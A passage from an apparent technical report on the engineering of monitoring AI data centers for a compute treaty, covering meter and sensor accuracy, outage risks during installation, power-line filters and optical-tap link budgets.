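| IEEE C57.13 | Current transformers, mainly in the US | 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 | Full accuracy at 100%, twice the error at 10%, no limit below that |
| ANSI C12.1-2026 | Alternating-current meters | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | A range of loads and test conditions |

Many specifications still cite ANSI C12.20 for the more accurate meter classes. ANSI merged that standard into C12.1 in 2022 and withdrew it, so a new agreement should cite C12.1.

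The range matters because data centers rarely load their circuits fully. Where two feeds share a load, each normally carries about half, so a sensor sized for the full load usually operates below 50% of its rating. Chauvin Arnoux Energy's *What class should I choose for the sensors*, a manufacturer's guide, recommends the S classes for measuring power. In a hall that fills up slowly, sensors could operate below 10% of their rating for months. Continental Control Systems' *Application Note* (2017) points out that the American transformer standard sets no accuracy requirement below that level.

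A class 0.2 transformer and a class 0.2 meter could have a combined error of 0.4% if both err in the same direction, or typically about 0.28% if their errors are independent. Continental Control Systems notes that laboratories commonly test submeters with their external transformers connected. This gives one error figure for the whole system, which an agreement should call for.

The sensor also adds phase error if it shifts the current wave slightly in time, because the meter then calculates the wrong φ. For a small shift β, in radians, the extra error in power is about β × tan φ. In Chauvin Arnoux Energy's example, a shift of a third of a degree adds 1% when the power factor is 0.5. At 0.95, the same shift adds about 0.2%. Server power supplies usually keep the power factor close to 1 under load, so phase error is a bigger problem for lightly loaded circuits and cooling motors than for a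 hall of busy accelerators. MicroDAQ's $77 clamp, with errors of up to 0.75% in current and half a degree in phase, would be accurate to within about 1% at a power factor of 0.95, before counting the meter's own error.

Current sensors don't always meet their accuracy class. Kaczmarek and colleagues tested three current transformers and five Rogowski coils at 50 to 150 amperes. A transformer sold as class 0.2 missed its limit because the meter connected to it was a lighter load than it was designed for. Three coils rated 0.2 by their makers also missed the strictest limits of that class, and one was off by more than 0.75%. The sensors missed these limits at the ordinary 50 hertz but handled higher frequencies well, so distorted current, which computer power supplies can produce, was not the main cause.

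Poor placement can reduce accuracy as much as using a cheaper sensor. One large Rogowski coil was accurate with the cable centered, but its error rose to as much as 1% when the cable moved. Iron rings are also sensitive to position. *Measurement System for Current Transformer Calibration from 50 Hz to 150 kHz*, a 2025 calibration paper, explains that an off-center conductor can push one part of the ring toward saturation while the rest stays less magnetized. Nearby conductors add their own magnetic fields, according to Mingotti, Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Proximity, Burden, and Position on the Power Quality Accuracy Performance*. Large feeders are even harder to measure accurately because each phase may consist of several cables. Guerrero, Platero and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Primary Cable Position on Accuracy*, study the wide rings that fit around such bundles, where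 the cables can lie in many positions.

If a technician nudges a coil while working nearby, the reading could change by several tenths of a percent even though the load hasn't changed. Fitting rigid spacers and photographing each sensor after installation would prevent most disputes over such changes.

### What 1% means at 100 megawatts

Suppose the inspecting party meters a site that draws 100 megawatts. An error of 1% is 1 megawatt, enough for about 550 accelerators at 1.8 kilowatts each. An error of 0.2% is enough for about 110. The numbers depend on the hardware:

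| Error | Power | Accelerators at 1 kW (H100) | At 1.8 kW | At 3 kW (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 MW | 2,000 | 1,110 | 670 |
| 1% | 1 MW | 1,000 | 550 | 330 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 MW | 500 | 280 | 170 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 MW | 200 | 110 | 70 |

The 2% row is realistic for cheap equipment. NREL, a US energy laboratory, evaluated a clamp-on system for measuring individual circuits, and the system's maker had promised errors below 2%.

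Whether a 1% error is acceptable depends on what the agreement forbids. A thousand H100s would need almost two and a half years to do the computation that 16,384 of them did in 54 days of training Llama 3. For a limit on the largest training runs, a 1% error at one site is probably tolerable. It becomes a problem if the limit is low, or if many sites each have a megawatt of unexplained power.

Estimating computation from power readings adds a much larger uncertainty. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the inspecting party multiplies the power by the chips' efficiency in operations per watt and adds up the result over time. But efficiency depends on the type of work, the temperature and the clock speed, and a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider just counting the hours that chips are active, which needs a much less precise meter.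 Scher and Thiergart think identifying the type of work from power alone would probably be difficult.

This weakens the case for accepting an outage to improve accuracy from 1% to 0.2%. The better meter would reduce the unexplained power by 0.8 megawatts, but it would reveal little about how the other 99 megawatts were used.

The same trade-off applies to where the meters go. Measuring each chip's power precisely would avoid the need to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, but Baker and colleagues warn that it could require redesigning the server to put a device between every chip and its power supply, which would add thousands of inline parts to the training cluster.

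### What more readings can recover

Averaging more readings from one sensor reduces random noise but not a constant bias. If a clamp reads 1% low, the average of a million readings from it will still be 1% low.

Separate sensors help more, provided that their errors are independent. For *n* equal feeders, the typical error in the total is:

error ≈ √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

where *s* is the typical error of each sensor on its own and *b* is the bias they all share. With 100 feeders and 1% sensors that share no bias, the error in the total falls to 0.1%, or about 55 accelerators at a 100-megawatt site. If a faulty calibration bench has given all the sensors the same 0.5% bias, the error is 0.51%, or about 280 accelerators, and buying more sensors from the same batch will barely change it. Using two manufacturers and two calibration laboratories would help.

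A known bias is easy to correct. An inspector can place a more accurate reference sensor on the same conductor for an hour, compare the readings and correct for the difference from then on. ISED's *S-E-07—Specifications for the approval of measuring instrument transformers*, a Canadian government document, defines correction factors for both ratio and phase errors. The reference Kaczmarek and colleagues used was accurate to 0.02%. The remaining error comes from drift, movement of the sensor and differences between the test conditions and normal operation.

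Even an uncorrected sensor can detect changes in power use, because a constant percentage error barely affects the measured difference. If a host added 300 accelerators, the reading would rise by about 0.54 megawatts whether the meter was 1% high or 1% low. But power demand during training ordinarily swings by far more than that, so readings from different times can be compared only if the host runs an agreed test load each time.

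The inspecting party can also check that the branch readings add up to the reading at the entrance, less the losses in between. Those losses can be several percent and vary with load, so a small discrepancy may only reflect normal losses. Baker and colleagues suggest checking power readings against the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off. Averaging can't recover power that bypasses the meters, so they also propose inspections for unmetered cables and generators.

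### Racks and 800-volt direct current

Inside many AI racks, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a vertical copper busbar. For now, a meter can avoid the busbar by measuring the alternating current entering the rack, though the reading then includes the few percent of power that the supplies lose as heat.

Measuring current with clamp-on sensors will get harder because Nvidia and its suppliers plan to move the conversion to direct current out of the rack and supply the rack with 800-volt direct current. The first systems are due in 2027. Ordinary current transformers don't work on direct current, because a steady current produces a steady magnetic field and only a changing field drives a current through the winding. A steady current can also saturate the iron core. A Rogowski coil also produces no output when the current is steady.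 The IEC (2012) standard for current transformers applies only to frequencies from 15 to 100 hertz.

Hall-effect sensors can measure direct current because they respond to the magnetic field itself rather than to its rate of change. Each has a small piece of semiconductor, usually in a gap in a magnetic ring, that produces a voltage proportional to the field. Some versions open like a clamp, so they can be installed without an outage. The main weakness of Hall-effect sensors is offset, a small reading when no current is flowing, which drifts with temperature. An offset of 1 ampere is negligible on a 2,400-ampere busbar but is about 0.6% of the 163 amperes that a 130-kilowatt rack would draw at 800 volts. To reset the zero, a technician has to remove the clamp or the host has to stop the current.

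Related sensors can be more accurate. *Optimal design of dual air-gap closed-loop TMR current sensor* describes a sensor with a different magnetic element, whose error stayed below 0.5% even with the wire 15 millimeters off center. Zero-flux sensors, which use a feedback current to cancel the magnetism in the ring, can reduce the error to about 0.1%. The most accurate ones are usually closed rings, so the host would have to disconnect the conductor to install them.

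Direct current has two advantages for metering. Power is voltage times current, with no phase error, and at 800 volts an inline joint runs much cooler. A 130-kilowatt rack draws about 2,400 amperes at 54 volts, which would produce 290 watts of heat in a 50-micro-ohm joint. At 800 volts the same joint would give off 1.3 watts. This makes inline shunts more practical, which is useful because ordinary clamps do not work on direct current. However, a break in a high-voltage direct-current circuit can sustain an arc, and every measuring wire needs insulation and fuses rated for 800 volts.

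Some standards for measuring direct current are still being developed. ANSI C12.1 covers only alternating current, and a separate standard, C12.32, covers direct current, according to In Compliance Magazine. The general IEC (2023) standard for these sensors now applies to high-voltage equipment. A new part for direct current up to 1,500 volts was still a draft in October 2024, when IEC registered it for committee review. An agreement that covers 800-volt racks should therefore state its own limits for error, offset and drift.

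A simpler option is to measure the alternating current before the conversion. Ordinary clamps still work there, but each would cover a row or a room instead of a rack.

### Using the meters the host already has

Data centers already measure their power use. The utility has a billing meter at the entrance, the switchgear has panel meters, and many power distribution units report the load on each circuit. The inspecting party could avoid installing most new hardware by checking these meters and then relying on them.

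The two sides would first compare each meter with a reference sensor under real load. They would then record its settings and software version, seal it, and attach a device that signs each reading so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. For their proposed sensors, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the host's supervision, with no remote connection, and the host could open a random sample of the devices. With host-owned meters, the inspecting party would open the sample instead.

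This adds almost nothing that could interrupt the supply, but the inspecting party has to trust a meter that the host, or a utility in the host's country, bought and controls. The seal also complicates maintenance, because a software update to fix a security flaw would invalidate the earlier check. The agreement would need a quick way to approve and retest an updated meter.

A compromise is to clamp a small sensor around the secondary wire of the host's existing current transformer. The inspecting party then gets its own reading without opening the circuit or relying on the host's software. The reading still depends on the host's transformer, which the inspecting party can check periodically with a reference clamp on the main conductor.

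For most existing sites, the best arrangement is probably to measure total power use with the authenticated utility meter and check it independently with split-core clamps on the main feeders. The host could fit solid rings during construction or maintenance that already requires a shutdown. Shunts and direct-connected meters are hard to justify on alternating current, since clamps can measure the current without carrying it.

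The accuracy figures below assume the equipment is installed well. The figures for shunts, socket meters and host meters are typical commercial values, not test results. Every option except the host's meters also needs voltage wires, and connecting them may require a separate short outage. If a fuse on those wires blows, some or all of the reading is lost, but the power stays on.

| Option | Typical accuracy | Outage needed to install the sensor | Consequence of failure |
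|---|---|---|---|
| Split-core current transformer, low-voltage output | 0.5–1% | None | Reading lost, power continues |
| Split-core current transformer, 5-ampere output | 0.5% | None | Reading lost, power continues; lethal voltage if the secondary opens |
| Solid-core current transformer | 0.2–0.5% | Yes | As for the split-core type with the same output |
| Rogowski coil | 0.5–1%, depending on position | None | Reading lost, power continues |
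| Split-core Hall-effect sensor (direct current) | About 1% | None | Reading drifts or disappears, power continues |
| Zero-flux ring (direct current) | About 0.1% | Yes | Reading lost, power continues |
| Shunt | 0.1–0.5% | Yes | A hot or broken joint can stop the circuit |
| Direct-connected socket meter | 0.2–0.5% | Yes | Electronic fault loses the reading; a bad contact can stop the circuit |
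| Host's own meters, jointly authenticated | 0.2–0.5% at the entrance, 1–2% on branches | None | Reading lost, no added risk to power |

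## Tripped circuits and accidents when working on live power systems

A technician usually has to open an electrical panel to fit even a split-core clamp, so most of the risk of metering power comes from installation. Power-line filters are riskier because they carry the full current and can trip a circuit at any time while in use.

The evidence here comes from safety rules, circuit calculations, surveys of data center operators and two accidents at ordinary data centers.

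### Opening a live panel

A clamp has to surround one phase at a time. If it surrounds a cable that contains all three, their magnetic fields cancel and the meter reads close to zero. The phases often separate only inside a panel or junction box, next to bare copper.

The main danger when working on live power systems is an arc flash. If a dropped wrench or a loose washer bridges two copper bars, the short circuit vaporizes metal and current keeps flowing through the hot gas. The blast can kill anyone nearby. An upstream breaker then cuts power to that section and everything it feeds. If the arc has damaged the switchgear, the host can't just reset the breaker, and replacement parts may be slow to arrive. *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a study from the data center advisory firm Uptime Institute, reports a global shortage of switchgear and other critical equipment (Donnellan, Lawrence and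 Weinschenk, 2026).

How badly an arc burns someone depends on how fast the breaker acts. An arc that would deliver 12 calories per square centimeter to a worker's chest in 0.3 seconds delivers only 2 if the breaker stops it after 0.05 seconds, though about 1.2 is enough to cause a second-degree burn. Many large breakers therefore have a maintenance setting that makes them trip faster while someone is working. The setting protects the worker but makes an outage more likely, because the main breaker may trip on a small fault that a branch breaker would normally clear by itself.

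In the United States, the safety standard NFPA 70E generally requires workers to switch off equipment of 50 volts or more, lock the switch open and test that no voltage remains before they work near exposed parts. An employer can make an exception if switching off would create a greater hazard or make the task impossible. Lost revenue does not normally justify an exception. Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations likewise allow live work only where switching off would be unreasonable.

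Fitting a clamp would rarely meet these tests, because it can be fitted just as well with the power off. The host may therefore have to shut down the panel to install a split-core sensor, even if the manufacturer truthfully advertises it as needing no outage.

Smaller mishaps can also cut the power. A worker's elbow can hit a breaker's trip button, or pulling one cable can loosen the one next to it. Metal shavings from drilling can cause a short months later. Drilling dust can set off a smoke detector, a risk that grows as detection systems become more sensitive. Donnellan and colleagues found that the share of outages due to fire suppression systems rose by six percentage points in a year, and they suspect that accidental activation is partly why.

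### Running on one feed

In a hall with two feeds, the host can switch off feed A and work on it safely while feed B carries the load. Until feed A is back on, though, a single failure on feed B would shut down everything it supplies.

Feed B is unlikely to fail at random during the work. If it fails once every five years (43,800 hours) on average and the job takes four hours, the chance of a failure during the job is about 1 in 11,000. Across 200 such jobs, the chance of at least one failure is still below 2%.

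Hidden faults are a bigger concern. If the load on each feed has reached 70% of its rating, feed B jumps to 140% when feed A is switched off. Feed B's breaker will eventually trip, possibly an hour later, while the technician has feed A disassembled. Some servers may also have an undetected dead power supply, or both cords plugged into the same feed. Llama 3's training used about 2,048 servers. If one in 500 had both cords in the same feed, about four servers would be affected, and switching off their feed would stop the whole run. According to Donnellan and colleagues, outages linked to distribution units, transfer switches and equipment with a single power cord all increased significantly in the latest survey.

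Some AI data centers may have no second power feed. Donnellan and colleagues note that companies built some large training sites quickly, with designs similar to those for cryptocurrency mining and relatively low resilience, although newer sites tend to be more resilient. Without a second feed, fitting a meter means stopping the machines. For training, a planned stop is often the better choice even where a second feed exists. The host saves a checkpoint and pauses the run, losing the time it takes to fit the meter and restart but no completed work.

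### Current transformers that protective relays also use

A protective relay measures current using its own current transformers and signals a breaker to open when it detects a fault. Disturbing one of those transformers can trip the breaker even when nothing is wrong with the power supply.

Many relays detect a fault to earth by adding up the three phase currents. In a healthy, balanced circuit these cancel:

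I_A + I_B + I_C = 0

Suppose each phase carries 1,600 amperes and a technician disconnects the current transformer on phase A. The relay now adds only the currents in phases B and C, whose vector sum is 1,600 amperes. If the relay's earth-fault setting is 400 amperes, it opens the breaker within about a second.

Technicians normally bridge the transformer's secondary to prevent a lethal voltage, but this also trips the circuit because the current then bypasses the relay. Relays that compare the current entering a section with the current leaving it can trip for the same reason. The technician therefore has to block the relay's trip signal before bridging anything. While the signal is blocked, the circuit depends for protection on a breaker further upstream, which is usually slower and cuts off more of the building when it trips.

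Giving the treaty meter its own transformers avoids most of this, but its wires may still run through the same crowded cabinet as the relay's. A cheaper option is to put a small clamp around the secondary wire of a transformer the host already has. The clamp should go only on transformers that serve meters, so that a technician who pulls the wire loose interrupts a reading instead of cutting power to a switchboard.

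### Power-line filters

The filters proposed for monitored pods are a clear example of a fully inline device. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a sheet-metal enclosure around eight Nvidia racks, with filters to keep the power cables from carrying hidden signals in or out. The pod has 64 power cables. MIRI estimates that the parts for all of the pod's defenses would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks, and expects the filters to be the most expensive item. It gives no figures for the filters' voltage drop, heat or leakage, so the figures below are calculated from assumed values.

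A filter of this kind has a coil in line with each conductor and capacitors from each conductor to earth. The coils impede high frequencies, and the capacitors divert them into the earth wire. Ordinary power passes through with small losses.

At 130 kilowatts per rack, each of the 64 cables carries about 16 kilowatts. If these are three-phase cables at 415 volts, that is about 23 amperes per phase. Suppose each coil has a resistance of 5 milliohms:

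voltage drop = 23 × 0.005 ≈ 0.12 volts, about 0.05% of the supply

heat = 23² × 0.005 ≈ 2.6 watts per coil, or about 8 watts per filter

The pod's 64 filters would then give off about 500 watts, compared with more than a million watts from the racks. The voltage drop is also harmless, because server power supplies tolerate changes of several percent. But if half the cables lose power, the current in the others doubles and the heat in each of their filters quadruples to about 32 watts. A host should therefore size the filters to carry the full load on one feed. MIRI suggests that the maker could embed the filter's electronics in clear resin containing reflective particles, to reveal tampering. Resin tends to trap heat, so the maker would need to test the finished block at full current.

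Leakage to earth is the more serious problem. The current through each capacitor is:

I = 2π × f × C × V

High-performance filters can have large capacitors. With 10 microfarads per phase, 240 volts to earth and 50 hertz:

I = 2π × 50 × 0.00001 × 240 ≈ 0.75 amperes

If the three capacitors were identical, their currents would cancel, just as the phase currents do. Capacitors with a tolerance of 10% can differ enough to leave up to 0.15 amperes uncancelled. If one phase loses power, the other two are unbalanced and the full 0.75 amperes flows to earth.

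| Protection | Typical setting | Mismatched capacitors (0.15 A) | One phase lost (0.75 A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-current device that protects people | 0.03 A | Trips | Trips |
| Residual-current device that protects against fire | 0.3 A | May trip | Trips |
| Earth-fault protection on a main breaker | Hundreds of amperes, up to 1,200 A in the US | No effect | No effect |

A residual-current device disconnects a circuit when the outgoing and returning currents differ. It may trip at anything above half its rating. A filter with mismatched capacitors would leak about 0.15 amperes, which is half the rating of a 0.3-ampere device, and the servers' own leakage would add to that. Trips would be most likely when the power comes back on, because the capacitors draw a brief surge as they charge. The leakage would not trip a main breaker, because even if all 64 filters lost one phase at the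 same time, they would leak only about 48 amperes in total.

The host should therefore find out what protection each circuit has before ordering filters. If rack circuits have residual-current devices, the host can use a filter with smaller capacitors, which blocks less, or raise or delay the trip setting if the electrical code permits it. Each filter also needs a secure earth connection, ideally two, because its metal case can become dangerous to touch if the only earth wire comes loose.

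A filter can also fail. A shorted capacitor would trip the breaker for that cable, and a bad joint would overheat. With three phases, 64 filters add at least 384 joints per pod. Each rack has eight cables, so it should keep running after losing one if the other seven have enough spare capacity. That spare capacity would also let the host install the filters one cable at a time.

MIRI acknowledges that commercial filters let some low-frequency signals through, and proposes a device that adds noise to the cable to mask them. That device would touch live conductors too, so it would need its own fuses.

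The planned move to 800-volt direct current would almost eliminate leakage once the capacitors had charged, because a capacitor passes no steady current when the voltage is constant.

### What outage surveys show

In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, half of the operators had suffered an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Power was the most common main cause, accounting for 45% of operators' most recent such outages. Backup battery systems were the most common source of major power outages, followed by transfer switches and generators.

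In a separate 2026 survey, 92% of respondents considered human error at least a minor contributor to their significant outages, split almost evenly between minor, moderate and major. The leading problem was staff not following procedures, and installation errors were also common. Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor and never as the primary cause, so the 45% and the 92% overlap. An outage caused by a technician tripping a breaker while fitting a meter could count toward both.

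These surveys suggest that work on power systems is risky, but they are a poor basis for estimating how risky. The 45% comes from only 96 respondents, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and the fall from 54% a year earlier could easily be chance. Respondents are anonymous, and Donnellan and colleagues warn that answers vary with a person's role.

The surveys also record outages but not how many jobs technicians carry out. To estimate the risk of fitting a clamp, a host would need to know how many clamps technicians have fitted without incident, and nobody collects that figure across the industry. Donnellan and colleagues do not yet focus on AI data centers either, because most opened recently and their designs vary so much.

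### British Airways, May 2017

On May 27, 2017, a data center near Heathrow airport lost power, and British Airways' computer systems failed. Weiss and Katz (2017) reported in *British Airways* that the airline canceled 479 flights that day, 59% of its timetable, and another 193 the next day. At least 75,000 passengers were stranded.

Willie Walsh, chief executive of British Airways' parent company IAG, said that an engineer had disconnected a power supply and that reconnecting it caused a surge, which did the major damage. The engineer had permission to be on site but not "to do what he did." Fortune's *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017) reports that the airline had already given a similar account of the surge. IBTimes UK's *Staff error blamed for British Airways travel chaos* quotes a leaked email from Bill Francis, IAG's head of group IT, who wrote that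 the loss of power bypassed the generators and batteries and that the uncontrolled return of power physically damaged the system.

The email would explain why the backup did not help. If someone opens a switch between the batteries and the servers, the servers lose power even if the backup works. Much of the treaty equipment would also go between the batteries and the servers.

British Airways (2017) reported £56 million in extra compensation and baggage claims in its half-year results. The airline and CBRE, the property company that managed the data center, went to court over the cause and then settled without admitting liability, according to DCD's *BA and CBRE settle dispute over 2017 data center outage*. No independent finding became public, so Walsh's explanation still comes from an interested party. Some experts blamed the design of the data centers, arguing that no single error should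 have been able to shut them down.

Installing treaty monitoring equipment could also lead to a rushed restart, although none of these accounts involves a sensor. If a panel loses power while someone is fitting a meter, the crew will want to restore it immediately, and restarting too hastily may do more damage than the outage.

### Daejeon, September 2025

The fire at the National Information Resources Service, South Korea's government data center in Daejeon, began while contractors were moving lithium-ion batteries from a server room to the basement as a safety measure. Some of the cells were 11 years old, and they stood 60 centimeters from live servers, according to Talib (2025), in *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*.

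*AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), gives the official timeline. At about 8:15 p.m. on September 26, a battery in a fifth-floor server room sparked and caught fire. (Talib places the ignition in the basement, but the official account is probably more reliable.) Staff cut power to the room at 11:02 p.m. and shut down the center's other systems early the next morning. All 709 government systems in the building stopped. Even the server rooms on lower floors could not restart until workers repaired their air conditioning. Full recovery took 95 days.

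Police first focused on the aged battery, as The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire Targets "Aged Battery" as Police Launch Dedicated Investigation Team* reported. Almost a year later, an audit by South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection, summarized in Financial News' *BAI* (2026), put most of the blame on how the contractors had done the work. The workers had not fully cut power to the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends, and the auditors presumed that sparks between two racks started the fire. The contractor had illegally subcontracted the job to firms not registered for electrical work. The data center had not required a work plan or checked who the outside workers were.

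The auditors also found that the fire agency asked to inspect the building five months before the fire, and an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). A data center full of treaty equipment would have even stricter access rules, so an agreement should guarantee that fire and electrical inspectors can still get in.

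The size of the disaster is little guide to the risk from sensors, because a charged battery holds energy that no switch can remove, while a current clamp holds almost none. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, but the fire destroyed a server room and data that had no backup elsewhere, which a tripped breaker would not do. The sensible precaution is to keep treaty meters away from battery circuits and measure the supply somewhere else. The failures of supervision are more relevant, because treaty work would also bring unfamiliar equipment, and possibly unfamiliar contractors, into a restricted building.

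### Safer ways to do the work

The safest routine for a hall with two feeds is to shut down one at a time. Before switching off feed A, the host measures the combined load and confirms that feed B can carry it. Staff then check that every server has two working power supplies on separate feeds. Once feed A is off, an electrician locks the switch, tests for voltage, fits the sensors, photographs them and tightens each joint to its specified torque. Power returns in stages so that thousands of power supplies don't draw their starting current at once. Feed A should then run under load for a day or so before work starts on feed B, because a new fault on A while B is off would leave the hall without a working supply.

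Test blocks can make this a one-time job. A test block is a set of terminals with a removable plug. An electrician wires it to the voltage connections and current transformers during construction or a planned shutdown. If the block is on the outside of the panel, technicians can later swap or recalibrate a meter with the door closed. The block shorts the current terminals together before the plug comes out, so the current transformer's secondary circuit never opens. Blocks for meters should look different from those for protective relays, since pulling the wrong plug could trip a breaker.

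The host's own qualified electricians should do the work while the inspecting party watches. They know the building, and the host has less reason to suspect tampering if no foreign technician works on its switchgear. Inspectors can pick each sensor at random from a sealed batch and check on camera that it closes around the right conductor, so they don't need to stand close enough for an arc to burn them. The Daejeon audit suggests further conditions: named workers with verified licenses, a written plan that both sides have reviewed, and no subcontracting without approval.

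Cankaya's system overview calls for deployment in weeks or months, but a large site may have hundreds of panels, and a host that is short of time will be tempted to open them with the power on. It would be better to start with the few meters at the utility entrance and add the rest during each panel's regular maintenance shutdown.

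## Passive optical taps and lost light

A passive optical tap needs no power, so the host's traffic keeps flowing even if the monitor behind it fails. But the tap diverts some of the light, and the fastest data center links have little to spare, so a tap could make a weak link drop out repeatedly.

The evidence here comes from link calculations, manufacturers' specifications and the experience of companies that run large networks. No operator appears to have published failure rates for an AI cluster before and after adding taps.

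### How a splitter copies traffic

To make a fused splitter, a manufacturer heats two glass fibers side by side and stretches them until their cores almost touch. Light in one core then leaks into the other, and the length of the joined region determines how much crosses over. One output continues to the receiving machine (the live link), and the other goes to the monitor. Both carry the same pattern of light, so the monitor gets a complete but dimmer copy of the data.

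A tap that adds a meter of fiber delays the signal by about 5 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel through a meter of glass. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs*, a manufacturer's guide, describes the delay from a tap as zero. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured latency of 5 to 6.5 microseconds for a tiny message between two machines in a training cluster, which is at least a thousand times as long as the delay from a meter of fiber.

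Each splitter copies the traffic in one fiber. 400GBASE-DR4, a common 400-gigabit link, uses eight fibers, four in each direction, so a full copy needs eight splitters. The link needs all eight fibers to run at full speed, so the dimmest fiber limits the whole link. Cankaya estimates 256 splitters for the links leaving a 256-GPU unit, which appears to assume one per link. With eight per link, the same unit would need 2,048. Splitters are cheap, but each one adds two splices to the live link.

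### A link budget, worked through

Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB):

loss in dB = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that gets through)

A loss of 3 dB means half the light is gone. A loss of 1 dB is about a fifth, and 0.5 dB is about 11%. Because the scale is logarithmic, an engineer can add up the losses along a link to get the total.

The link budget is the maximum loss allowed between a link's transmitter and receiver. For 400GBASE-DR4, which reaches up to 500 meters, it is 3.0 dB. Fluke Networks' *Short-Reach Single-Mode Data Center Applications Put Reflectance on the Radar* (2025), a test equipment maker's guide, explains that the limit falls to 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light back toward the laser. It suggests designing for 2.7 dB because connectors get dirtier with use.

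Cankaya assumes a loss of 0.4 dB per kilometer of fiber and 0.35 dB per connection. For a 500-meter link with four connections:

fiber: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 dB

connections: 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 dB

left over: 3.0 − 0.2 − 1.4 = 1.4 dB

The tap has to fit into what is left. Its cost to the live link is:

tap loss = −10 × log₁₀(share kept) + 0.3 dB

The extra 0.3 dB covers 0.2 dB for imperfections in the splitter and 0.1 dB for the two splices. In the table, a 90/10 splitter keeps 90% of the light on the live link and sends 10% to the monitor. A negative number means the link exceeds its budget.

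| Splitter | Tap loss | Left over with 4 connections | With 2 connections | With none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tap | 0 dB | 1.40 dB | 2.10 dB | 2.80 dB |
| 95/5 | 0.52 dB | 0.88 dB | 1.58 dB | 2.28 dB |
| 90/10 | 0.76 dB | 0.64 dB | 1.34 dB | 2.04 dB |
| 70/30 | 1.85 dB | −0.45 dB | 0.25 dB | 0.95 dB |
| 50/50 | 3.31 dB | −1.91 dB | −1.21 dB | −0.51 dB |

A 50/50 splitter loses too much light even for a link with no connections. Yet Siemon's *Optical Network Tapping*, a cabling manufacturer's guide, calls 50/50 the most common ratio, so an off-the-shelf tap could be unsuitable.

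### How the numbers compare with Cankaya's conclusion

Cankaya rates a tap as feasible if it leaves at least 1.5 dB, marginal if it leaves 0.5 to 1.5 dB, and infeasible below that. The note's summary describes both 90/10 and 95/5 taps as feasible on single-mode links between pods, whether the link has two connections or four. But by the note's thresholds, only the 95/5 tap with two connections is feasible at 500 meters, and the other three combinations are marginal. At 100 meters, a 90/10 tap with two connections just reaches 1.5 dB. With four connections, neither tap would reach 1.5 dB even if the fiber lost no light. "Feasible" in the summary seems to include marginal links.

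However, the note may also count too many connections. It includes the plugs at the two transceivers, so a link that passes through two patch panels (boards where technicians join cables) has four connections. Siemon leaves the transceiver plugs out of the budget. By that count, a link with two patch panels has two connections and a direct cable has none. Three of the four combinations are then feasible, and the fourth, a 90/10 tap on a link with patch panels, is marginal.

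Connector quality can matter more than the choice between these two splitters. In *Optimizing New Short-Reach Singlemode Deployments with Verified Ultra-Low Loss (ULL) Components*, Bernstein warns designers to use a connector's maximum loss, not its "typical" loss, which no manufacturer guarantees. The paper comes from Siemon, which sells low-loss connectors, but the warning is reasonable. It lists losses of 0.60 to 0.67 dB for standard multi-fiber connectors and 0.30 to 0.50 dB for the best grade. Bernstein also notes that links through a cross-connect, an extra set of panels that makes rewiring easier, have four connections, not counting the transceivers. Four standard connectors at 0.6 dB each would leave only 0.4 dB for a tap, less than even a 95/5 tap needs.

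A link that exceeds the budget may still work, because the limit is set for the weakest transmitter and the least sensitive receiver that the standard allows, and most equipment does better. But the host loses the standard's assurance that the link will work, and could have trouble getting support from the manufacturer. NVIDIA's *MMS4X00-NS400 400Gb/s Single-port OSFP Single-mode DR4 Transceivers Product Specifications* describes a link with a maximum reach of only 100 meters and two patch panels, and doesn't mention a tap in that description.

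Using transceivers built for longer distances can add margin. A proposal to the IEEE P802.3df Task Force (2022), a group that develops Ethernet standards, allows 4 dB of loss for a 2-kilometer version of the same 400G link. On a 500-meter link with four connections, this would leave 1.64 dB after a 90/10 tap, making the tap comfortably feasible. A second proposal to the task force keeps the limits at 3 dB for 500 meters and 4 dB for 2 kilometers while doubling the speed of each fiber, so faster links need not have smaller loss budgets.

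### Why the monitor needs more light

A 95/5 splitter weakens the live link only slightly but gives the monitor very little light. Engineers express optical power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is 1 milliwatt and −10 dBm is 0.1 milliwatts. Cankaya gives 0 to +3 dBm as typical for each fiber leaving a 400G transmitter. After the splitter and splices, the monitor gets −10.3 to −7.3 dBm from a 90/10 tap and −13.3 to −10.3 dBm from a 95/5 tap.

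Whether that is enough depends on the receiver and the signaling speed, measured in gigabaud (billions of symbols per second). Each symbol carries two bits, so a fiber running at 53 to 56 gigabaud carries about 100 gigabits per second, and one at 112 gigabaud carries about 200. Cankaya's headings give 400G and 800G per lane, but those are the speeds of a whole four-lane link. The margins below follow from the figures the note cites, which come from laboratory results by Chen and colleagues, Okamoto and colleagues, and Declercq and colleagues, and from the datasheet of a commercial transceiver.

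| Receiver | Weakest readable signal | Margin with a 90/10 tap | Margin with a 95/5 tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector with signal correction, 56 gigabaud (Chen) | −9.7 dBm | −0.6 to +2.4 dB | −3.6 to −0.6 dB |
| Ordinary detector without correction, 56 gigabaud (Okamoto) | About −6 dBm | −4.3 to −1.3 dB | −7.3 to −4.3 dB |
| Avalanche photodiode, 53 gigabaud (commercial) | −12.1 dBm | +1.8 to +4.8 dB | −1.2 to +1.8 dB |
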